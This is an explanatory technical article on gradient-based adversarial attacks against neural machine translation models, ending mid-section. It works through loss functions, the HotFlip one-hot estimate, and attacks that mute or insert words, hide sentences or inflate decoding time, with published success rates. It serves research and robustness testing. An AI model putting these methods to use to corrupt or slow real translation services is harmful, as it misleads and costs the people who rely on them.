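# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on neural machine translation: how they choose edits, what they cost, and how tokenisation breaks them

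## How a translation model reads text and what a white-box attacker can see

Neural machine translation translates text with a neural network trained on large collections of sentences and their human translations. People use it to read foreign web pages, produce drafts for human translators and talk across languages. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) puts the output of Google Translate alone at hundreds of billions of words a day. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually only a little, to make such a network fail. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack by Wallace and colleagues on an English-to-German system. The system translated "Save me it's over 100°F" correctly, but when the attackers changed 100 to 102, the temperature in the German sentence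 became 22°C.

Gradient-based attacks use calculus to find such changes. The attacker computes how small changes to the input would affect the model's error, and uses the result to decide which words or letters to replace.

Mistranslations can do harm even without an attacker. In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook, with an Arabic greeting that means roughly "good morning". Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to a Haaretz report quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). Israeli police arrested the man on suspicion of incitement and soon released him, a police spokeswoman confirmed to Magid (*Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, 2017). No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. Facebook apologised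 in a statement that appears in Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'*, but did not explain the error.

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, open with this case and attribute it to a confusion between two words that differ by one character. Magid also reports a one-letter difference. That explanation is uncertain, because commenters at Language Log pointed out that the one-letter neighbour means "slaughter them", an awkward match for "hurt". Some proposed other causes, such as a rare dictionary sense of the verb the man used. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, give firmer evidence that one character can matter this much. Their system translated a Chinese sentence as "suicide bombing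 in jerusalem". When they removed one character from the word for "bombing", leaving a shorter word with the same meaning, the output became "eastern jerusalem explores a case of eastern europe".

### Tokens

Jurafsky and Martin use the English sentence "The green witch arrived" as their running example, with the Spanish translation "Llegó la bruja verde". A network computes with numbers, so a program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, each of which has an entry in a vocabulary fixed in advance.

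Word tokenisation gives this sentence four tokens. Zou and colleagues chose a vocabulary of 30,000 entries for their word-level system. A model with a vocabulary of that size replaces every word outside it with the same "unknown" token, so misspellings as different as "wjtch" and "grxen" become identical inputs.

Character tokenisation gives 23 tokens, counting the spaces. It can represent almost any spelling, but the sequences are long. The character-level translation models that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked in 2018 are a compromise. Small filters slide over the letters of each word to build one vector for that word, and the rest of the network works on the sequence of word vectors.

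Subword tokenisation lies between the two and is standard in current systems. Byte pair encoding (BPE), the simplest method, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, so common words end up whole and rare ones in pieces. The unigram algorithm instead starts from a huge vocabulary and prunes it. The two methods can cut the same word differently. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, BPE splits "corrupted" into "cor" and "rupted", while unigram splits it into "corrupt" and "ed". Because the pieces depend on the exact spelling, a one-letter edit can change how many tokens a word has and which ones they are.

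### Encoder, decoder and the choice of output

The model next looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector typically several hundred numbers long, in a table. If the tokeniser has left all four words of the example whole, there are four embeddings. The encoder, which is the first half of the network, passes them through a stack of layers in which every position draws on the others, and outputs one vector per token. By then, the vector for "green" contains some information about "witch".

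The second half, the decoder, produces the Spanish one token at a time. At each step it receives the tokens produced so far and takes a weighted mixture of the encoder's vectors, an operation with the name cross-attention. It then assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Given only a start symbol, a good model puts a high probability on "Llegó"; given "Llegó", it does the same for "la", and so on until a marker for the end of the sentence comes out on top. For a source sentence $X$ and a translation $Y = y_1, \dots, y_m$, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

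$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, X)$$

A decoding algorithm picks tokens from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which can miss the most probable sentence. In a made-up example from Jurafsky and Martin, the first token is "yes" with probability 0.5 or "ok" with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding takes "yes", whose best continuation has probability 0.4, so the sequence has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The sequence "ok ok" has a higher probability, 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the *k* best partial translations at every step, with *k* usually between 5 and 10 in translation.

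### The loss and its gradient

During training, developers compare the decoder's probabilities with a human translation. The loss adds up, over all output tokens, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one:

$$L(X, Y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, X)$$

The earlier tokens in this formula come from the human translation. Even if the model would have begun with "La" instead of "Llegó", the training program supplies "Llegó" when it computes the loss on the second token. This practice, called teacher forcing, keeps an early mistake from affecting later predictions. It also makes the loss a smooth function of the network's weights and embeddings, because no token has to be chosen along the way.

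In use, the model has only its own earlier output to go on, so the loss under teacher forcing is an imperfect guide to how the system will translate an edited sentence. Beam search adds another complication. Ebrahimi and colleagues computed gradients for their translation attack with greedy decoding, even when the system under attack used a beam of width 4. Correct gradients through a beam would have required a special decoder architecture and more computation.

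The gradient itself comes from a backward pass, which runs the calculation in reverse from the loss through the decoder and the encoder. Training uses it to adjust the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and asks for the derivative with respect to the embedding $e_i$ at each source position:

$$\nabla_{e_i} L = \left( \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{i1}}, \dots, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{id}} \right)$$

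If the third entry of the gradient for "green" is 2, then raising the third number in that embedding by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.002. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent description that is more useful for choosing replacements. It represents the text as a table with a row for each position and a column for each vocabulary entry. Each row has a 1 in the column of the token at that position and zeros elsewhere. Looking up an embedding then means multiplying a row by the embedding table, so the gradient also has entries for the zeros, including those for tokens absent from the sentence. The attacker uses these entries to make a first-order estimate of how each replacement would change the loss.

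On images a gradient is nearly all that an attacker needs. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, shifts every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss. In the notation of *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025), where $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $y$ the correct output:

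$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

If $\epsilon$ is small enough, a person sees no difference. Text has no equivalent step, because moving the embedding of "green" slightly gives a vector that belongs to no token, and nobody can type that vector into a translation service. The attacker has to switch to another token, whose embedding may be so far away that the derivative at "green" poorly predicts the effect of the switch. The switch may also change the meaning for human readers, so Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) argue in *Seq2Sick* that an attack on text should alter as few words as possible, whereas an attack on an image can alter most of the pixels.

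Character edits are less likely to change the meaning for a human reader, since people read through typos, but they don't make the change inside the network any smaller. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) changed "local" to "loral" and looked up the words with the most similar vectors in its character-level classifier. The closest was "moral", and "local" was not in the top five.

### Access, and how to measure damage

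All of this requires the attacker to run the backward pass. A white-box attacker can do so because they have the model's parameters, which also let them read the embedding table and compute the probabilities at each decoding step and any gradient. A black-box attacker can only submit text and read the output. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla language models, defines black-box attacks as those that assume only this query access. Definitions of white-box access vary a little, but the parameters are what matter for the attacks on translation. The medical questionnaire study includes the training data in what the attacker knows, although it considers only attacks that don't need the full training set, because medical data is often hard to obtain.

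Whether an attacker can realistically get white-box access depends on the system. Anyone can download the NLLB and Helsinki translation models, which are the models attacked in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues, 2026). A user of a commercial web service has only black-box access.

Researchers usually measure how much an attack has damaged a translation by comparing the output with a human reference. BLEU, long the usual measure, calculates the proportion of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and penalises output that is too short. Researchers commonly report scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Before any attack, Zou and colleagues' English-to-German Transformer (the Transformer is now the standard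 encoder-decoder design) scored 29.05, and their subword Chinese-to-English Transformer scored 44.06.

The second measure, chrF, counts sequences of characters. It averages the precision $P$ (the share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference) and the recall $R$ (the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output) over several lengths, and combines them, usually with recall weighted twice as heavily:

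$$\text{chrF2} = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

Jurafsky and Martin use chrF to score the output "witness of the past," against the reference "witness for the past,". They ignore spaces and use sequences of one and two characters. All 17 of the output's characters and 13 of its 16 pairs match the reference, which gives $P = 0.906$. The reference has 18 characters and 17 pairs, so $R = 0.855$, and the score is 0.86. The wrong preposition lowers the score only slightly, as one would hope. But chrF compares only short sequences, so moving a long phrase to the wrong place may hardly change the score either.

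Neither score measures harm. The outputs "attack them" and "fish bicycle" both share no words with the reference "good morning", but Ebrahimi and colleagues rightly call the first a much worse translation. An attacker also cannot follow the gradient of BLEU, because a count of matching words does not vary smoothly with the embeddings. A gradient attack therefore always optimises a surrogate loss, a differentiable quantity that the attacker hopes will change with translation quality.

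### From HotFlip to the objections of Zou and colleagues

Gradient-guided editing of text began with classifiers. In December 2017 *HotFlip* used gradients to rank character replacements and fool a model that sorts news stories by topic. Replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed the model's label for one story from World, at 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, at 95%. In 2018 two groups attacked models that output sequences. Cheng and colleagues optimised embeddings and mapped them back to real words, while Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou extended the character edits to translation from French, German and Czech into English. Kalikman and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Sadrizadeh and colleagues as an example of later work in embedding space. Their own method, from August 2026, takes its gradients from a separate network that predicts how hard a text will be to translate from the source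 alone. A month later Zogaj and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to train a language model to rewrite sentences into harder ones. Both 2026 groups want harder test sets because good systems now score too closely together on the standard ones.

Zou and colleagues had also turned to reinforcement learning, and they justified the choice with two objections to gradient search. They call it inefficient because of the "formidable computation for gradients", and less viable for more complex architectures. They also object that an attacker computes the surrogate loss for one particular tokenisation of the text, so that loss "risks being invalidated by any perturbation that changes tokenization". They note that Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou had kept to character-level systems, and that Michel and colleagues (2019) had explicitly excluded edits that change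 the tokenisation.

Zou and colleagues were arguing for a rival method, but both complaints can be checked. For the first, one can count the forward and backward passes a search needs for each sentence and compare that computation with what the alternatives need. For the second, one can turn the edited tokens back into text, run the tokeniser again, and see whether the model still receives the tokens the attacker chose.

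## What the attacker optimises

The surrogate loss in a gradient attack, also called the adversarial loss, depends on the attacker's goal, which may be any bad translation, a translation with or without a particular word, a missing sentence, or an output long enough to waste computing time on the server. Zou and colleagues object to these losses and to the computation their gradients require. They argue that a loss that scores each output token needs "high-quality targets", meaning good human translations, which an attacker may not have.

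### A worse translation of any kind

An untargeted attack aims for any drop in translation quality. Ebrahimi and colleagues reuse the training loss $L$ (log-loss) and look for the edited source $X'$ that maximises $L(X', Y)$, where $Y$ is the reference translation. *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (2019) uses the same loss but limits how much the edited sentence may differ in meaning from the original.

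The log-loss has no upper limit, so the search can favour edits that raise the loss without changing the translation. If the model gives a reference token a probability of 0.01, an edit that lowers it to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the loss, but the output may well stay the same because the model was already unlikely to choose that token.

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, maximise the chance of an error instead:

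$$L_{adv}(X', Y) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log\left(1 - P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, X')\right)$$

Each term is the log-probability that the model gets token $t$ wrong, assuming it got all the earlier ones right. A token the model has no chance of getting right contributes zero, the highest possible value, so the attacker has nothing more to gain from it.

The log-loss also gives the most weight to tokens that the model already gets wrong, while the loss of Michel and colleagues gives the most weight to those it gets right. If the correct token has probability $p$, a small decrease in its logit (the network's raw score for the token, before conversion to a probability) raises the log-loss at a rate of $1-p$ and the loss of Michel and colleagues at a rate of $p$. When $p = 0.99$, these rates are 0.01 and 0.99.

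Attackers can easily achieve a low BLEU score, whichever loss they pick. When Ebrahimi and colleagues inserted one random character into every French word, their model's score fell to 4.85. Choosing the insertions by gradient lowered it only slightly further, to 4.74. The gap was wider when they replaced characters (6.98 for random edits, 4.27 for gradient-based ones), but they concluded that untargeted damage is a poor way to compare attackers on such a brittle system, and proposed more specific goals.

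### Muting one word, pushing in another

Ebrahimi and colleagues mute a word in the translation by maximising only that word's term in the log-loss. An attacker might do this to hide sensitive information from a translation system, or to reverse a meaning by removing "not" or "joked". They replace one word with another by maximising the log-probability of the new word. In one example, they changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut", and the English output described the man as a psychopath instead of a therapist.

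A good attack of this kind leaves the rest of the translation alone, so they needed a success test that penalises collateral damage. Let $T$ be the model's original translation, $T_{adv}$ its translation of the edited sentence, and $T_p$ the result of a perfect attack. For muting, $T_p$ is $T$ with an unknown-word marker in place of the target; for pushing, it is $T$ with the new word there. The attack succeeds if

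$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T, T_{adv})}{\text{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \geq \alpha$$

The division is necessary because even a perfect attack changes one word and so lowers BLEU a little. A higher $\alpha$ makes the test stricter. An unchanged translation would also pass the test as written, so the test makes sense only when the attacker has already removed the word.

One of their attacks removed a swear word from a sentence about feminists but also disturbed the words around it, for a ratio of 0.52. Another added one letter to "Feministin" and replaced another, which changed "feminist" to "ruin" in the translation and left the rest intact, for a ratio of 1.00.

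With both of these goals, the gradient attacker's advantage over one who edits at random is much clearer. But pushing a chosen word into the translation is hard. Ebrahimi and colleagues usually aimed for the word that the model ranked second at the target position. When they aimed for the word ranked hundredth, the success rate was less than a tenth as high. The attacker also had to change much more of the text. In one successful case, they turned the German "Wettbewerb" into "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt" to replace "competition" with "throwaway" in the translation.

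### Hinge losses for whole outputs and keywords

Cheng and colleagues build their losses in *Seq2Sick* from logits instead of probabilities. Their first goal is an output that doesn't overlap with the original one. Let $s_t$ be the token at position $t$ of the model's original translation, and $z_t^{(y)}$ the logit of token $y$ at that position when the model reads the edited sentence. The attacker minimises

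$$L_{\text{non-overlap}} = \sum_{t=1}^{M} \max\left\{-\epsilon,\; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{y \neq s_t} z_t^{(y)}\right\}$$

If the original token has a logit of 7 and its best rival has 5, the position adds 2 to the loss. This contribution turns negative once the rival leads and stops falling when the lead reaches $\epsilon$, which makes this a hinge loss. Beyond that point the position has no gradient, so the search concentrates on positions where the original token still leads or trails by less than $\epsilon$.

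The "non-overlapping" loss compares the outputs position by position, so the two translations can still share words. One of Cheng and colleagues' successful attacks replaces "Ein Kind im Wasser" with a sentence that begins "Kinder sind in der Wasser". Both contain "Wasser", but it is the fourth word in the first and the fifth in the second. Adding one word to the start of an otherwise identical translation could therefore count as a complete change.

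Their second goal is an output that contains every word on a list of keywords $k_1, \dots, k_{|K|}$, in any position:

$$L_{\text{keywords}} = \sum_{i=1}^{|K|} \min_{t}\; m_t\!\left(\max\left\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{y \neq k_i} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k_i)}\right\}\right)$$

The minimum over $t$ picks the position where keyword $k_i$ is closest to being the top token. The mask $m_t$ keeps two keywords from being assigned to the same position. Suppose the keywords are "Hund" (dog) and "sitzt" (sits), and the third position is the easiest for both. Without a mask, both keywords' terms would target that position, where only one word can be the top token. The mask returns infinity for any position whose top token is already a keyword and leaves the value unchanged elsewhere, so once "Hund" is the top token at the third position, the minimum for "sitzt" must come from another position. Cheng and colleagues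 describe the mask as a rule for the remaining keywords, so a keyword that has found its place presumably drops out of the sum, although the formula taken literally would also exclude "Hund" from the third position.

They tested both losses on a word-level English-to-German model, using 500 short English sentences averaging 11.5 words. The keywords were random German nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

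| Goal | Success | Words changed | BLEU of edited source against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-overlapping output | 89.4% | 3.5 | 0.349 |
| One keyword | 100.0% | 1.8 | 0.705 |
| Two keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 | 0.303 |
| Three keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 | 0.205 |

With three keywords, the attack changes nearly half of an average sentence, so it is hard to call the result the same input. The attacked model was also an LSTM, an older recurrent design. Against a subword Transformer, the success rate for one keyword was 17% lower.

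Cheng and colleagues' 100% success rate with random keywords seems surprising, given that Ebrahimi and colleagues saw success collapse with unlikely words. However, Cheng and colleagues' test differs in that it allows whole words to be replaced, accepts the keyword anywhere in the translation, and doesn't require the rest of the translation to stay intact.

The freedom to choose the position seems to matter a lot. Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, minimise the ordinary log-loss of a keyword $w$ at a single position $k$, but choose that position afresh at every step:

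$$k = \arg\min_{i} \left( \max_{j} z_i^{(j)} - z_i^{(w)} \right)$$

Fixing the keyword's position in advance sharply reduced the success rate. When the position was free, unlikely words were no harder to insert than likely ones. From English to French, the attack succeeded for 76% of sentences when the model ranked the keyword second, 81% when it ranked tenth and 86% when it ranked hundredth. From English to German, the rates were 79%, 75% and 81%. However, less likely keywords led to edits that changed the meaning of the source sentences more. For translation into French, the similarity between the edited and original sentences fell from 0.91 to 0.84, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

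However, a keyword can appear in the output of a correct translation, because the edited source may now contain the keyword's equivalent. In a *Seq2Sick* example with the keywords "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits"), the attack inserted "dog" into an English sentence about two men on a beach. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, used a bilingual dictionary to count such cases among 1,418 English sentences for translation into Chinese. *Seq2Sick* appeared to succeed on 59% of the sentences, but 44% of those successes were invalid for this reason. An attack designed to remove a word from the translation had the opposite problem. In 68% of its successes, the source no longer contained the word whose translation was supposed to disappear.

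Wu and colleagues therefore define muting more strictly. The attacker may not touch the target word in the source, every translation that the dictionary gives for it must be missing from the output, and the edited sentence must stay fluent. Let $H$ be the set of tokens in those translations and $\mu$ a margin. At each decoding step, the loss is

$$\sum_{h \in H} \max\left(z^{(h)} - \max_{y \notin H} z^{(y)} + \mu,\; 0\right)$$

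The attacker minimises a loss summed over all steps, plus a penalty for text to which two language models assign low probability. This attack succeeded on 73% of the test cases against a Transformer, compared with 47% for an adapted *Seq2Sick*.

### Missing sentences, changed verdicts and endless output

Some later goals concern the translation as a whole. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, look for a single word to insert between two sentences so that the model translates the first and skips the second. If $A$ is the first sentence, $B$ the one to hide and $w$ the inserted word, they minimise

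$$L(A \,\|\, w \,\|\, B,\; f(A))$$

where $f(A)$ is the model's own translation of $A$ alone and $\|$ means concatenation. In one example, "Although" was enough to make an English-to-French model drop a sentence about a password. The attack counts as a success if the new translation is within five token edits of $f(A)$. That tolerance is generous when the hidden sentence is as short as "it's all fake", since its whole translation might fit. But for the successful attacks the average BLEU between the two translations was at least 0.95 on a scale to 1, which leaves little room for extra words.

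Across five hidden sentences, the attack succeeded on average in 76% of cases against one English-to-French model and 71% against another, but in only 50% against the English-to-German model. Longer sentences were harder to hide. The English-to-German model skipped "I planted the bomb" in 71% of cases, but skipped a longer sentence about a password in only 14%.

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, try to change the class of the translation, for example from a negative film review to a positive one. A classifier applied to the translation must favour a new class by a logit margin of at least 2, and the BLEU score between the new and old translations must be below 0.4. The BLEU limit is meant to exclude attacks that fool the classifier with a good translation. In one successful attack, changing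 "a solidly entertaining little film" to "a solidly goofy little film" produced a French translation that called the film disgusting.

The classification-guided attack searches by trial, using only the outputs of the translation model and the classifier rather than gradients. Comparing it with gradient attacks shows how little an untargeted loss controls the class of the translation. The classification-guided attack changed the class of 40% of English-to-French translations of film reviews, as judged by a second classifier not used in the search, while gradient attacks that aimed only to disturb the translation changed between 2% and 10%.

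A translation can also be costly without being wrong in any particular way. The decoder runs once for every output token, until it produces the end marker or reaches a fixed maximum. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *NMTSloth*, found that nearly all of the public translation models they examined set this maximum between 500 and 600 tokens, far above the length of a normal sentence. They try to delay the end marker by minimising

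$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(p_i^{\text{end}} + p_i^{o_i}\right)$$

Here $o_i$ is the token that the model currently produces at step $i$, and $p_i^{\text{end}}$ is the probability of the end marker at that step. Chen and colleagues include the second term because the end marker's probability depends on the tokens before it, so disrupting those tokens gives the attacker more ways to prolong the output.

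In one case, adding a single "b" to a German word raised the translation time from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds. On average, replacing one token increased the number of decoding steps by about 2,700% for one model, 307% for a second and 25% for a third.

### Does the attacker need a human translation?

Most of these goals don't require reference translations, so the objection about high-quality targets doesn't apply to them. Muting and pushing start from the model's own translation. *Seq2Sick* uses either the original output, which the attack tries to avoid, or keywords that the attacker picks. The sentence-hiding attack aims for the model's translation of the first sentence, and *NMTSloth* needs only the current output and its probabilities. Wu and colleagues' attack needs a dictionary but no translated sentences.

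The objection does apply to the untargeted losses as their inventors use them, because both the log-loss and the loss of Michel and colleagues require a reference translation. Zou and colleagues also supplied references when they ran gradient search as a baseline, to make the baseline strong. Their own method uses references during training, when its reward is the drop in a translation score measured against them, and a second network learns from translated pairs to recognise edits that change the meaning. After training, the method needs only source sentences.

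An attacker without references can also translate the unedited sentence with the target model and use the output as $Y$. The formulas stay the same, but the attacker now looks for a translation that differs from the model's earlier one, which might itself be wrong. In an example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, the German source gives the year 1901 and the city of Frankfurt, but the model's translation has 1931 and France. An edit that led the model to write "1901" and "Frankfurt" would raise the loss computed against the old output, even though it would improve the translation.

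The model's own output is in one respect a better target than a reference translation. With greedy decoding, every token in the output is the model's top choice, so an edit that makes another token more probable at any position changes the output. A reference usually contains wordings that the model would never have produced, and the log-loss gives those tokens the most weight. If the system translates well, the risk of rewarding edits that correct its translation should be small, and the attacker loses little by not using a reference.

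A large difference between the translations before and after an edit shows that the model is unstable, but judging whether the second translation is worse requires a reference translation or a competent reader. Even a reference can mislead if the edit has changed the meaning of the source.

### The loss under teacher forcing and the translation that comes out

Teacher forcing causes a problem that is harder to fix. After the model's first real error, the loss is computed on a translation that the model is no longer producing.

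In the earlier example, "The green witch arrived" with the reference "Llegó la bruja verde", the model might give "Llegó" a probability of 0.52 as the first token and "La" 0.45, and an edit might change these to 0.47 and 0.50. The first term of the log-loss rises by only 0.1, but a greedy decoder now begins with "La", and every later token depends on that choice. The rest of the translation may then be badly wrong. The loss doesn't measure this, because the attacker's program still supplies "Llegó" when it scores the second token.

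An edit can also raise the loss without making the translation wrong. If the edit cuts the probability of "Llegó" to 0.05, the first term rises by 2.3, but the model may still write "La bruja verde llegó", a correct translation in a different word order.

Using the model's own greedy output as the target removes the mismatch at the start of the search, because the supplied tokens are the ones the decoder would have chosen. The mismatch returns as soon as an edit changes the output. An attacker can decode again after each edit and compute the loss on the new output, much as Wu and colleagues record the logits at the actual steps of beam search. The gradient is still incomplete. Choosing the top token has no useful derivative, so the backward pass treats the tokens chosen so far as fixed. The gradient therefore measures how an edit would change the probabilities at each step of the current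 output, but does not capture the effect of switching to a different output.

Most of these attacks therefore use the loss only to propose edits, then check the decoded translation. The keyword attack of Sadrizadeh and colleagues stops when the keyword appears in that translation, regardless of the loss. Their sentence-hiding attack compares the decoded output with the intended one at every iteration. Chen and colleagues translate all the candidate edits and keep the one with the longest output. Wu and colleagues draw up to 100 edited sentences from their optimised distribution until one passes the test.

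These checks need extra runs of the model, and they must use the same decoding method as the system under attack, because an edit that works with greedy decoding may fail against beam search. They catch false successes, but the attacker never tries an edit that the loss ranks too low, even if it would have ruined the translation.

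## Estimating the effect of an edit from one gradient

An attacker has too many possible edits to try one by one. With a vocabulary of 40,000 words, the size that Michel and colleagues used for their word-level models, a 20-word sentence has about 800,000 possible single-word replacements. *HotFlip* introduced a way to score all of them from one gradient.

### From a derivative to a score

Recall the table of zeros and ones, with a row for each position in the sentence and a column for each vocabulary entry. Researchers call its rows one-hot vectors. Replacing symbol $a$ with symbol $b$ at position $i$ changes two numbers in row $i$: the entry for $a$ falls from 1 to 0, and the entry for $b$ rises from 0 to 1. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi and colleagues write such a "flip" as a vector $v$ with −1 in column $a$, +1 in column $b$ and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying it by the gradient gives the first-order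 estimate:

$$L(x+v) - L(x) \;\approx\; \nabla_x L \cdot v \;=\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

The derivatives exist because the network can also compute with values between 0 and 1. A row with 0.9 for "green" and 0.1 for "grey" produces a blend of the two embeddings, although no text corresponds to it. The estimate extends the slope at the original word in a straight line to the new one.

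Looking up an embedding means multiplying the row by the embedding table, so the derivative for symbol $b$ is $e_b \cdot g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position $i$. That gives the form that Michel and colleagues use:

$$\text{estimate} = (e_b - e_a) \cdot g_i$$

A single matrix multiplication produces the estimates for every word at every position. Michel and colleagues point out that it takes no more computation than calculating the logits in the forward pass.

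The term for the old symbol, $e_a \cdot g_i$, is the same for all replacements at one position, so it matters only when the attacker compares positions. Suppose the gradient entries are 5 for the current word and 6 for the best candidate at one position, and −2 and 3 at another. The estimated changes are 1 and 5, so the second position is the better choice, although its candidate has the smaller entry. Kalikman and colleagues build their shortlist from the raw entries, which can give a different order from the estimated changes. They limit the harm by computing the exact score of every candidate they go on to consider.

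### Insertions, deletions and swaps

Character-level attacks can also insert, delete and swap letters. Ebrahimi and colleagues treat each of these edits as a set of flips. Suppose the model stores "witch" with an empty slot after it. Inserting an x after the w gives "wxitch", which takes five flips: i becomes x, t becomes i, c becomes t, h becomes c, and the empty slot becomes h. Deleting the i takes four flips, because the later letters move left and leave a blank at the end. Swapping i and t takes two. The estimated effect of an edit is the sum of the estimates for its flips.

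Long edits have an unfair advantage in this comparison because their estimates add up more terms. *HotFlip* corrects for this by dividing each estimate by the length of the edit's vector. A vector made of $N$ flips contains $N$ entries of −1 and $N$ of +1, so its length is $\sqrt{2N}$. An insertion with five flips and an estimate of 3.0 then scores $3.0/\sqrt{10} = 0.95$, just below a single flip with an estimate of 1.5, which scores $1.5/\sqrt{2} = 1.06$. The division puts different kinds of edit on a comparable scale, but the resulting score no longer predicts the change in loss. The *HotFlip* attacker chose flips about 80% of the time, and deletions twice as often as insertions. In later work on translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues tried dividing by this length and by the sum of the absolute entries ($2N$), but neither made much difference.

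Estimates for insertions and deletions are probably less reliable than those for flips, because they treat a shift of letters as a chain of flips. In these character-level models, a sliding filter that detects "itch" can detect it just as well one place further along, so moving those four letters may change the loss very little. The estimate still counts each letter as replaced. The method also relies on the shift ending with the word. This suits a character model that stores each word separately, but not a subword model, where one new letter can change the token boundaries.

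### Why distant replacements mislead

A small invented example shows how the estimate can fail. Let the embeddings have two numbers each, with the current word at $e_a = (1, 0)$ and the gradient $g = (0.4, -0.2)$. A distant candidate lies at $(3, 1)$ and a near one at $(1.5, 0.1)$. The differences from the current word are $(2, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.1)$, so the estimates are

$$2 \times 0.4 + 1 \times (-0.2) = 0.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times (-0.2) = 0.18$$

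An attacker who wants to raise the loss would pick the distant word. Now suppose that the slope changes along the way, with a curvature (second derivative) of −0.5 in every direction. Writing $\delta$ for the difference between the two embeddings and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, the true change is

$$g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta \;=\; g \cdot \delta - 0.25\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

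The squared distances are 5 for the distant word and 0.26 for the near word. The distant word therefore changes the loss by $0.6 - 1.25 = -0.65$, and the near word changes it by $0.18 - 0.065 = 0.115$. The ranking reverses because the distant word, which had the higher estimate, lowers the translation loss.

The estimate grows in proportion to the distance, but the error grows with the square of the distance. The distant word is 4.4 times as far away as the near one, so its error is 19 times as large. If the curvature were positive, the distant word would do more damage than predicted rather than less. But an attacker who takes the highest of hundreds of thousands of estimates will still tend to pick words whose estimates are too high.

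Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the same approximation in interpretability research, where attribution patching uses a gradient to predict how a model's output would change if a researcher replaced the activity of one internal component. They split the error into the curvature term above and a remainder that grows at most with the cube of the distance. They also propose a warning score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the estimate. A score near 1 means that curvature alone could cancel or reverse the predicted effect. In the example, the distant word scores 2.1 and the near one 0.36.

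Zhang and Wang correct suspicious estimates by computing the curvature term, which takes an extra backward pass for each component they correct. An attack on text can use the same gradient to estimate the effect of every candidate replacement, but the curvature term depends on $\delta$, so it would have to be computed separately for each one. It would be better to run a single forward pass on the edited sentence, which gives the exact loss with less computation.

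A remedy that needs less computation is to consider only nearby words. Michel and colleagues allow replacements only from the original word's ten nearest neighbours, partly to preserve the meaning and partly to keep the straight-line assumption plausible. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) make the same argument about large language models in *GlitchMiner*. They search for glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that a model fails to repeat on request, by estimating how uncertain the model would be about each token. The method considers the current token's 32 nearest neighbours by default. Across ten language models, it generally found fewer glitch tokens with larger neighbourhoods.

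Wu and colleagues attribute this to the estimate's errors over long distances. Another possible cause is that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space, as earlier researchers had noticed. A search that stays close to one glitch token may therefore find others regardless of how accurate its estimates are.

Restricting replacements to nearest neighbours can weaken the attack even when it improves the estimates, because it excludes damaging words along with those whose effects are poorly estimated. Against Michel and colleagues' French-to-English subword Transformer, unrestricted replacements lowered chrF by 25%, compared with 19% for nearest neighbours. Some of the extra damage presumably came from replacements that changed the French sentence's meaning.

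### Dot product, cosine or sign

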